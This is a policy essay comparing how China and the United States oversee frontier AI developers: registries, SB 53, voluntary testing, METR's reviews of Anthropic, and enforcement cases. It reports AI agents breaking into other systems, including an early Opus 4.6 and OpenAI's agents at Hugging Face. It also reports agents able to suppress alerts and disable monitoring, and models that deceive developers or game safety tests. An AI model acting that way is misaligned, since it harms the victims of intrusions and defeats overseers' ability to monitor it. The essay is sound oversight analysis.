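The strongest objection to the case for state direction is that the Chinese state is many governments, which often want different things. Lin, a former American intelligence analyst, argues that market forces drive Chinese AI as much as the state does, and that more than thirty provincial governments are funding rival AI champions. Each government has its own money, favoured companies and idea of success. Anhui province justifies the investments in its AI plan by citing competition with other regions, and does not mention national security or Beijing's priorities there.

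American Affairs traces this rivalry to how officials win promotion. They need visible achievements in industries that Beijing considers strategic before they move to their next post. One result is that local governments compete to offer companies the most generous compute vouchers, which typically cover 30 to 60% of a company's bill for renting computing power. Most vouchers are worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. Hangzhou also pays developers 1 million yuan for making a model open source.

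Local governments pay companies to complete the CAC's filing process. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025. Qian found dozens of cities offering between 500,000 and 5 million yuan per filing.

A company that spends 1 million yuan adapting an open model and preparing the paperwork would come out 4 million yuan ahead with Xuhui's reward, even if it never found a customer. Such filings take up officials' time and make the registry a worse guide to who is really building AI. Qian suspects some filings are attempts to collect a reward rather than signs of innovation. But the money also draws companies into a registry they might otherwise have tried to avoid.

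The rewards could also put pressure on the officials who check the models. A district that wants to boast about its AI industry would like the Shanghai CAC to approve as many models as possible. But provincial offices demand higher scores than the draft standard requires, which suggests that local pride has not made the checks lax. A provincial official probably has more to fear from a chatbot that insults the Communist Party than from a disappointed district government. That fear may not extend to dangers such as cyberattacks, which are harder to spot in a chatbot's answers.

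*Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages* (Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau, 2026) also lists "destructive competition among sub-national governments" among China's economic difficulties. *Techno-Federalism* (2025), an article in the Harvard National Security Journal, treats Chinese AI policy as an interplay between central government, local government and the market. But most of the evidence concerns waste and duplicated investment. Lin gives no example of a province protecting a developer from the CAC, which would be a much more serious problem for oversight.

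### Whether Beijing can overrule them

Defenders of the Chinese system can reply that provinces compete only as far as Beijing lets them. National law overrides local rules, and the Communist Party decides which local officials to promote. Beijing can also step in when a company becomes important. In April 2026, for example, Chinese regulators ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company, months after the deal. Lin concludes that Beijing would decide what happened to any winners the competition could produce.

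Yu goes further and treats local rivalry as part of the design. In Yu's account of "managed pluralism", the state plans power stations together with data centres, steers public buyers towards Chinese chips, and uses university funding and quotas to train more engineers, while provinces and cities compete to attract talent and investment. The central government can then let many companies try different things within limits it sets, without choosing a winner in advance.

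Some local policies fit this description well. Beijing's city government offers vouchers that refund 40% of the cost of computing on Chinese-made chips but only 30% on foreign ones, which serves the national goal of self-reliance. Guizhou specialised in data centres because it had cheap hydroelectric power and a cool climate, and it did so without waiting for instructions from the central government.

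But Xi himself has complained that the management in managed pluralism sometimes fails. In July 2025, he criticised officials for crowding into AI, computing power and electric vehicles. "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" he asked. That year, the government launched a campaign against involution, or *neijuan*, which is competition so fierce that it destroys profits across an industry. DeepSeek still announced a permanent 75% price cut for its V4-Pro model in 2026. Lin argues that a government trying to exploit this competition and suppress it at the same time is improvising more than it is following a strategy.

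Beijing can overrule one company or province more easily than it can change what thirty provinces have an incentive to do. It can stop a sale or keep a chatbot offline with a single decision, but to end the duplication it would have to stop rewarding officials for the visible successes it also wants. Beijing has tried for years, with limited success, to reduce overcapacity in batteries, solar panels and electric vehicles, where provinces competed in much the same way.

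## What each government learns about models before and after release

Officials can't stop a dangerous model unless they know that it exists and what it can do. China requires companies to report nearly every public chatbot to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before launch, but the CAC mostly asks what the chatbot might say. American developers largely choose what to tell the federal government. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to disclose more about catastrophic risks, including those from models they have not released.

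| What officials might want to know | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| That a model exists | Before a public launch, but not if the company keeps it internal | Usually at release, earlier if the developer volunteers it |
| Its training data | Sources, filtering and share of foreign data, on the developer's word | A public summary, under a California law |
| Its dangerous abilities | Mainly whether it produces forbidden content | Voluntary federal tests, plus developers' own findings on models covered by SB 53 |
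| Its use inside the company | Nothing from filings | Summaries of catastrophic risk every three months, for models covered by SB 53 |
| When it changes | Rarely, since new versions share the old entry | A new report after a substantial change, for models covered by SB 53 |
| What went wrong | Illegal output and serious network incidents | In California, mainly deaths, injuries and enormous losses |

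### What Chinese filings leave out

The filings give the CAC a good list of public services but a poor record of how they change. In 2025, DeepSeek released R1, V3.1 and V3.2, Alibaba released several Qwen-3 models, and Moonshot released Kimi K1.5 and K2. Qian points out that the registry has only three entries for all of these models, for DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. But a new version can be a very different product. DeepSeek's V3 answers directly, while R1 first works through a problem at length, which made it much better at mathematics and programming.

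The CAC intended to track updates through a second registry, for algorithms that generate content, but only a few developers refiled. Provincial officials may hear about new versions informally, but they will not have tested them.

Filings also omit anything a company keeps from the public. Qian lists internal tools, non-public research such as military work, and services abroad. Filings also leave out specialised systems built for a single business customer. ByteDance could therefore use a new model for a year to write its own software, or to help train the next model, without filing it.

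A developer has to finish a model before submitting it, so filings give the CAC no information about a training run in progress, when an intervention could still stop the model from being built.

The tests concentrate on content and social stability. A chatbot that refuses 97% of the forbidden questions could also be very good at finding security holes in banking software, and the required question bank would probably not reveal that ability.

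Other parts of the Chinese state may know more than the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published tests in 2025 that covered help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, as well as deception and self-copying. The national AI fund can ask DeepSeek questions as a shareholder. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this information reaches the CAC, or what the US National Security Agency knows about American models.

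China has stricter rules for some incidents. Since November 2025, the CAC has required companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents on their networks within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. If a developer's AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital would have to report the damage. But it might not know that an AI agent had caused it, and the developer might not know either.

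### What CAISI learns from voluntary tests

CAISI relies on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Its testers have examined whether models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, which provides much more detail about dangerous abilities than a Chinese filing does.

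The tests can find problems that a developer has missed. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had discovered two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An intruder who combined them with another attack could have taken over the computer about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

But a developer can decline to take part, offer only some of its models, or end the agreement. Tests shortly before release also come too late to reveal what a model did during months of internal use. Because the White House has not published its testing framework, outsiders do not know what the testers look for or what result would worry them.

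CAISI has no equivalent of the CAC's file on training data. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers of public generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including where it came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. No official has to approve the summary.

### What SB 53 requires

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Legislators who act early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. California therefore chose to let companies design their own safety practices, require them to disclose the evidence, and use that evidence to write better rules later.

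SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". An operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

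Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, covering matters such as the intended uses and any restrictions. No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its frontier models or how it manages them. Large developers have three further duties:

- They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. With each new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and disclose how far outside evaluators took part.
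- Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally.
- They must not make materially false or misleading statements about how they carry out or comply with their safety framework.

The law counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Companies can remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

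China's filing system has no equivalent of the reports on internal use. But these reports summarize the company's own assessments, so an official who reads one learns what the company concluded, not what the model did.

Only California's attorney general can enforce these duties in court, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic earns $65 billion a year, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A public finding that the company had lied about safety would probably hurt it more than the fine.

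Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result;
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or suffers injury;
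- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

An AI agent could therefore break into another company and steal its data without triggering the first three, if nobody was hurt and the damage was below the catastrophic level. The fourth would apply only if the agent had also deceived its developer in a sufficiently alarming way.

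*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, which happened within the law's first year. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said it was a mistake to settle for a narrower law than the one the governor vetoed in 2024. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but later asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

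California has since prepared for outside checks but does not yet require them. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two newer laws. One creates government-approved auditors whom developers may hire, and the other creates a register of people who audit AI. In November, a report commissioned by the governor proposed independent monitors inside AI companies. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to start working with the legislature on the report's proposals in January.

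### Models below the compute threshold

At full speed, one of Nvidia's H100 chips performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If 25,000 of them run at 40% of that speed, they perform 10¹⁹ operations per second between them, and reach SB 53's threshold in:

10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁹ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

The threshold was meant to identify the most capable models without testing them first, but it no longer does so reliably. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan added that outside estimates had usually been too high.

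The figure in SB 53 includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other important modification. Anthropic's figure also includes these later stages, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. So most of the year's Claude models appear to fall outside the law's definition.

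The law still covers Anthropic as a frontier developer if it has trained or begun training at least one model above the threshold. In the discussion under the LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the Mythos and Fable models exceeded it, that Opus 5.5 probably did, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably did not. But the main duties apply only to frontier models, so the law requires no release report, summary of internal risks or incident report for a Claude model below the threshold. Anthropic publishes safety assessments of its smaller models anyway, but the public will stay informed about them only if it continues.

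The definition still covers some models that look too small. If a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and then updates it three times, using 1.5 × 10²⁵ each time, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁶, so the third update makes it a frontier model. A developer could also use a huge model's answers to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. The definition does not mention distillation, so the smaller model could have much of the larger one's ability without being covered by the law.

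Every year, better training methods allow more capable models to stay within the compute threshold. Nesov estimates that recent improvements let developers get the same result with about a third of the compute. If so, a model that once needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations now needs 10²⁶ and no longer exceeds the threshold. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition.

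One option is to lower the training-compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations, the figure at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A federal bill that Anthropic reportedly drafted would use this figure. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports David Sacks's objection that it would eventually cover much smaller start-ups. The objection is fair if every covered company faces the same duties. A law could instead require a short notice from every developer whose model exceeds the threshold, and reserve expensive audits for large companies or for models that do badly in tests.

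Regulators could also measure ability more directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Loss reflects better methods as well as more compute, but Kaplan notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A model could become much better at hacking during that stage while its pretraining loss stayed the same. Regulators would therefore still need to test the finished model, work that a threshold was meant to reduce.

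### What METR saw inside Anthropic

Anthropic has probably given outside evaluators more access than any other leading developer has, so its dealings with the evaluator METR show roughly how much a willing company reveals. METR has no legal powers over Anthropic.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, but METR found the sample too small and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because Claude Opus 4.6 had been public for some time, and neither METR's tests nor anyone's experience suggested that the model could automate research in an important field.

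The public cannot notice problems with a model that stays inside the company, so that source of reassurance is missing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered its models as of 15 July. The most capable was "Model 2", which was slightly stronger overall than Mythos 5 and available only to Anthropic's staff.

METR's October review covered the section of Anthropic's Risk Report on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It did neither, though METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

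The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested, so an official who read only that version would have come away with too favourable a view.

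METR had much better access for a second assessment published in November, including a private version of the report and extensive internal data. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

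METR could share its broad conclusions but not most of the reasons for them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. A government inspector with a legal duty of confidentiality could read such evidence without publishing it. But much of the evidence could be interpreted in several plausible ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it, so more access would not have settled the question by itself.

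Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks people are discussing audits of AI companies before the science can support them. Financial auditors check accounts against agreed standards, but AI companies make no standardised safety claims that an outsider could check in the same way. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. A model may do well on a safety test only because training taught it to pass that test.

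Developers also don't always know what their own models have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic discovered only in August while gathering records for METR. SB 53's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so it never starts for an incident that goes unnoticed because the company did not search its records. If Nesov's guess about Opus 4.6 is right, the model was also too small for the reporting duty to apply.

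### How much depends on the number of companies

Exchanging the two countries' rules would change what officials know even if the number of companies stayed the same. A common estimate of the compute needed for training is:

operations = 6 × parameters × pieces of text

DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3% of the threshold in California's SB 53. If China had had the same law, its officials would have learned nothing about V3 from it. China's rule, applied in the United States, would have required Claude to be registered before its first public release, but would not have covered Model 2 or most later versions of Claude.

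Most of the gaps in the table therefore come from how the laws are written. China could require a one-page notice of each new version, or of each powerful internal model, at little cost no matter how many developers it has. California could widen its definition of an incident without hiring many more people to read the reports.

The number of companies matters more when someone has to examine the models closely. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment, carried out between mid-February and mid-March 2026, of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR, a non-profit, covered half of the American developers of very large models in that month, but it could not have covered half of a field of sixty.

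Those four companies had agreed to take part. With only eight developers, each one that declines leaves a large gap, particularly if it has the strongest model. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Regulators know this because Anthropic chose to publish it, and no American law requires its competitors to publish the same figure.

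## What each government can force developers to do

An official who learns that a model is dangerous still has to get its developer to fix or withdraw it. The US and Chinese governments have both forced large technology companies to change their practices, sometimes within days. American companies often ask a judge to overrule the officials, which large Chinese companies rarely do.

### Ant, Alibaba and Didi

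Jernite and colleagues describe China's crackdown of the early 2020s as an attempt to limit the power of the largest technology companies. The crackdown began with Ant Group, the payments company controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. In October 2020, shortly before Ant was due to sell its shares, Ma publicly criticised China's financial regulators. On 2 November, they summoned him and published draft rules on online lending. The Shanghai stock exchange suspended the listing on 3 November, two days before trading was to start.

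Ma's speech probably affected the timing, but the regulators also had a serious concern about Ant's lending. Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans and kept only about 2% of them, or 34 billion yuan, on its own books. Banks and other investors would bear most of the losses if borrowers stopped paying. The draft rules required online lenders to fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. Applied to Ant's whole portfolio, that would have been 510 billion yuan, 15 times what it held.

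Ant reorganised under the central bank's supervision instead of suing. Ma gave up control in January 2023, and regulators fined the company 7.1 billion yuan (just under $1 billion) that July.

China's market regulator fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for making merchants sell only on its platform. It opened its investigation in December 2020 and imposed the fine 107 days later. The fine was 4% of Alibaba's sales in China, and the law allowed up to 10%. Alibaba accepted it without an appeal. American competition cases take far longer. The Justice Department sued Google over its advertising technology in January 2023, and three years and eight months later the judge refused to break up the business.

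Didi, a ride-hailing company, sold shares in New York on 30 June 2021 despite Chinese officials' worries about the security of its data. The CAC announced a review on 2 July and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app on 4 July. Didi left the New York exchange a year later, after its shares had lost more than 80% of their value. The CAC then fined the company 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and two of its executives 1 million yuan each. The app returned to the stores in January 2023.

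### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus, which makes AI agents, began in Wuhan and Beijing. It moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and Meta bought it that December. China's Ministry of Commerce announced on 8 January 2026 that it was assessing the deal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. China's planning commission ordered the companies to undo the deal on 27 April. Manus executives reportedly could not leave China freely during the review, according to The Online Citizen's *China blocks Meta’s US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry* (2026).

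Beijing could act this quickly because of the law it chose. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that export controls and data rules gave officials no power to reverse a change of ownership. A merger review would have given them that power, but it would have been slow, and officials would have had to show evidence of harm to competition and publish their reasons.

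The 2021 rules on the security of foreign investment require neither. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) gives time limits of 15, 30 and 60 working days for the three stages of a review, though officials can extend the last. The order was one sentence long. It gave no reasons and did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

Meta could do little in response, because China's Foreign Investment Law makes a security-review decision final. By June, Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). Manus announced in August that it would be independent again. In October, it raised more than $500 million and was reopening its Beijing office (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*).

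CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, defended the order as a way to stop companies from shedding their Chinese identity. Zhou thinks the government wanted to keep the United States from gaining advanced technology, data and skilled people. Neither explanation concerns the safety of Manus's agents.

American officials have similar powers. A government committee, CFIUS, reviews foreign investments for security risks, and Zhou considers its discretion about as broad as Chinese regulators'. But American courts have set some limits. In 2012, President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farms near a naval site. In 2014, an appeals court ruled that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. This protection is modest, because the judges could not review the president's security judgment, but Meta had no equivalent protection in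 China.

### Labels on ByteDance's apps

Since September 2025, China has required visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The labels must stay on downloaded files (Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*). In April 2026, inspectors from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) found labeling failures in three ByteDance products: the video editor Jianying (known abroad as CapCut), the character app Catbox, and the image and video generator Dreamina (Jiang (2026), in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*). Reuters reported that officials summoned those responsible, ordered corrections, gave warnings and imposed penalties, but the CAC gave no details of the penalties.

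The largest fine for a serious violation of the Cybersecurity Law, one of the laws the CAC cited, is 10 million yuan ($1.49 million). ByteDance makes that much profit in about 20 minutes. It has more to fear from losing an app, as Didi did, or from penalties on its managers. Chinese law lets companies challenge administrative penalties in court, but ByteDance has good reason not to, because it needs the CAC's approval for its next chatbot.

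Two days later, the CAC began a four-month campaign against harmful AI content. Inspectors were also to check whether developers had registered their models and had proper safety reviews, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). Companies could at least learn in advance from the labelling rules what they had to do, while Manus's founders had no published rule to consult about moving to Singapore.

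### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon on the condition that nobody used it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI suppliers to permit any lawful use. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave the company three days to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated Claude a supply-chain risk, a label meant for products that an enemy might use for spying or sabotage. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

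The government did more than cancel its contracts with Anthropic. President Trump banned the company from all federal agencies, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked both wider bans, ruling that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. In her view, the government cannot treat national security as "a blank check" for punishing its critics (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

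A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

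In defence of the Pentagon, Thayer (2026) reasonably argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could buy its AI elsewhere. Thayer's argument does not justify the government also stopping other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

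Here, the government used its power to try to remove a safety restriction. If Hegseth had been able to compel Anthropic outright, the military would have had an unrestricted Claude by the end of February. Anyone who wants officials to have more power over developers has to account for uses like this one.

### The NSA's request to pause

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the very hard mathematical problems that keep encrypted bank transfers and private messages secure. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked them to pause the work, partly for fear that China would steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused.

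By the time Anthropic (2026) published its joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, the two companies had restricted access to their findings, kept their methods secret and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also adding safeguards to stop the models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The government apparently got a good deal of cooperation without the companies publicly promising to stop.

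VandeHei also reports that the NSA sometimes slows the release of models, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Federal testing is officially voluntary, but developers may comply because if they refuse, they could lose contracts or face export restrictions like those the Commerce Department placed on Anthropic's newest models in June.

An arrangement like this is easier to run when only three companies have to keep the secret. VandeHei thinks the government showed "smart, proactive thinking" here, and a quiet warning may well have been the safest way to handle the discovery. But the government has not published its standard for rejecting a model, and a developer has no obvious way to appeal. In that respect, the NSA's reviews are more like the CAC's private tests than California's published rules.

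### Subpoenas and lawsuits

The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported. The commission reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. It was using its power over unfair and deceptive business practices, so it could not bring a case just because a model was dangerous. If a company refuses a subpoena, the commission has to ask a court to enforce it. A company that complies still does not have to change anything until it settles with the commission or loses a case.

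On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). SB 53 did not cover the break-in, so Bonta had to rely on older laws. He accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about safety and of being a "public nuisance", a legal idea that courts first applied to things like blocked roads.

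*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (Straits Times, 2026) reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta called the break-in one of "80 known incidents". OpenAI says the state has singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. California will have to persuade a judge that the break-in was foreseeable and that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, and OpenAI can dispute both claims. The suit has already put some useful facts in one public document, including Bonta's point that OpenAI had found its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

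Developers also sue states. Elon Musk's xAI sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, the law on training-data summaries, arguing that it exposed trade secrets and forced the company to speak. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law. In April, xAI sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, and the Justice Department joined on xAI's side. In May, before that law took effect, Colorado replaced it with a narrower one. The lawsuit may have hastened the change, but businesses and the state's governor had already spent two years pressing for changes.

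### Whether size protects a company

The table compares how long the main cases took.

| Case | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Regulators summon Jack Ma | Exchange suspends the listing | 1 day |
| Didi | CAC announces a review | CAC orders the app's removal | 2 days |
| Anthropic | Hegseth demands new terms | Hegseth designates Claude a risk | 7 days |
| Alibaba | Regulator opens an investigation | Regulator imposes a fine | 107 days |
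| Manus | Ministry announces an assessment | Planning commission blocks the sale | 109 days |
| OpenAI | Company discloses the break-in | California sues | 118 days, with no ruling yet |
| Google | Justice Department sues | Judge refuses a break-up | 3 years, 8 months |

Officials in both countries can act within days when they control something a company needs, such as a stock market listing, a place in the app stores or a government contract. They take longer when they have to show that the company broke the law, and much longer when they have to prove it to a judge.

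Alibaba was worth more than $800 billion in October 2020, yet it accepted its fine without contesting it. Ant and Didi also dominated their markets, and size may even have made all three companies targets. China's ability to discipline companies therefore can't depend mainly on having many small ones, and the state's power seems to matter more than a firm's size.

It probably also affected how the cases ended. The government fined and reorganised the companies but did not close them, and it became friendlier once it wanted their help with growth and AI. These are only the disputes that became public, and a large company may win private concessions that a start-up would not get.

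In the United States, large companies are better able to resist the government because they can afford to go to court. Anthropic could pay for two lawsuits while losing business, but a start-up with 50 employees might have accepted Hegseth's terms within the three days. Employees of OpenAI and Google, technology trade associations and 149 former judges also filed briefs supporting Anthropic. ByteDance could afford equally good lawyers, but Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party.

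### What speed is worth

An order can be fast and still be wrong. Suppose officials order a developer to take a model offline, and that such orders are right 80% of the time. When they are right, each month that the model stays online does $1 billion of harm. When they are wrong, each month offline costs the developer and its customers $500 million. The expected cost then depends on when the order takes effect and how soon somebody can correct it:

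- If officials act at once but take 18 months to correct a mistake, as long as Didi's app was missing, the cost is 0.2 × 18 × $0.5 billion = $1.8 billion.
- If officials must first win in court, which takes six months, the cost is 0.8 × 6 × $1 billion = $4.8 billion.
- If officials act at once and a judge reviews the order within six months, the cost is 0.2 × 6 × $0.5 billion = $0.6 billion.

The last arrangement, which combines Chinese speed with American review, is realistic, since Judge Lin ruled almost six months after Hegseth's designation. It is the best of the three if officials are right more than a third of the time. Without any review, acting at once is better than waiting for a court only if officials are right more than 60% of the time.

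The example assumes that judges always rule correctly, although two courts reached opposite conclusions about Anthropic within a month. It also assumes that harm builds up slowly. If a model could cause mass deaths within days, the case for acting first would be much stronger.

How often officials are right depends partly on whether anyone can check their decisions. Lin gave her reasons in a 59-page decision that Hegseth's supporters could read and criticise. China's planning commission did not explain its Manus decision, and Chinese reporters have little freedom to investigate a security order. American officials can be secretive too. The encryption discussions stayed private for months, but journalists eventually reported them.

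Regulatory mistakes can be expensive. Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion of market value during the crackdown, though the property slump and pandemic lockdowns contributed. Some of the policies may have been worth the cost, such as making Ant keep more of the risk from its loans. But investors could not tell which company regulators would target next, and that uncertainty also hurt companies that had done nothing wrong. O'Melveny expects the Manus order to similarly discourage foreign investment in companies with Chinese origins.

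American policy has not been very predictable for AI developers either. Reuters called Anthropic's designation unprecedented, and a developer reading the law in January is unlikely to have expected it. The difference is that Anthropic could get part of the decision reversed.

The best argument for the Chinese system is that it can act quickly in an emergency, provided the CAC notices the danger. If a public chatbot began helping people attack hospitals, the CAC could take it offline the same day without first finding a law that applied. California took four months just to sue OpenAI, and it had to use laws written for other purposes.

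American courts matter most when the government itself wants something dangerous. Anthropic was able to keep its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, at great expense, and to argue for them in public. A Chinese developer that refused its own military's demand to drop such limits would have no independent court to protect it.

The United States could pass a law that lets officials suspend a dangerous model immediately and gives the developer a hearing within weeks. The draft SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers. China would find it harder to add independent review, because the Communist Party would have to let judges overrule its security officials.

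## Whether more competition means less safety

A developer that spends three extra months testing a model gives its rivals three months to catch up. The more rivals it has, the more likely one of them is to use the time, so a crowded industry could end up less careful than a concentrated one. If so, Chinese regulators have the harder job. Economic models of AI races mostly support this argument, but the record of American and Chinese developers fits it less well.

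### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow it down, so its score is:

score = *c* − *s*

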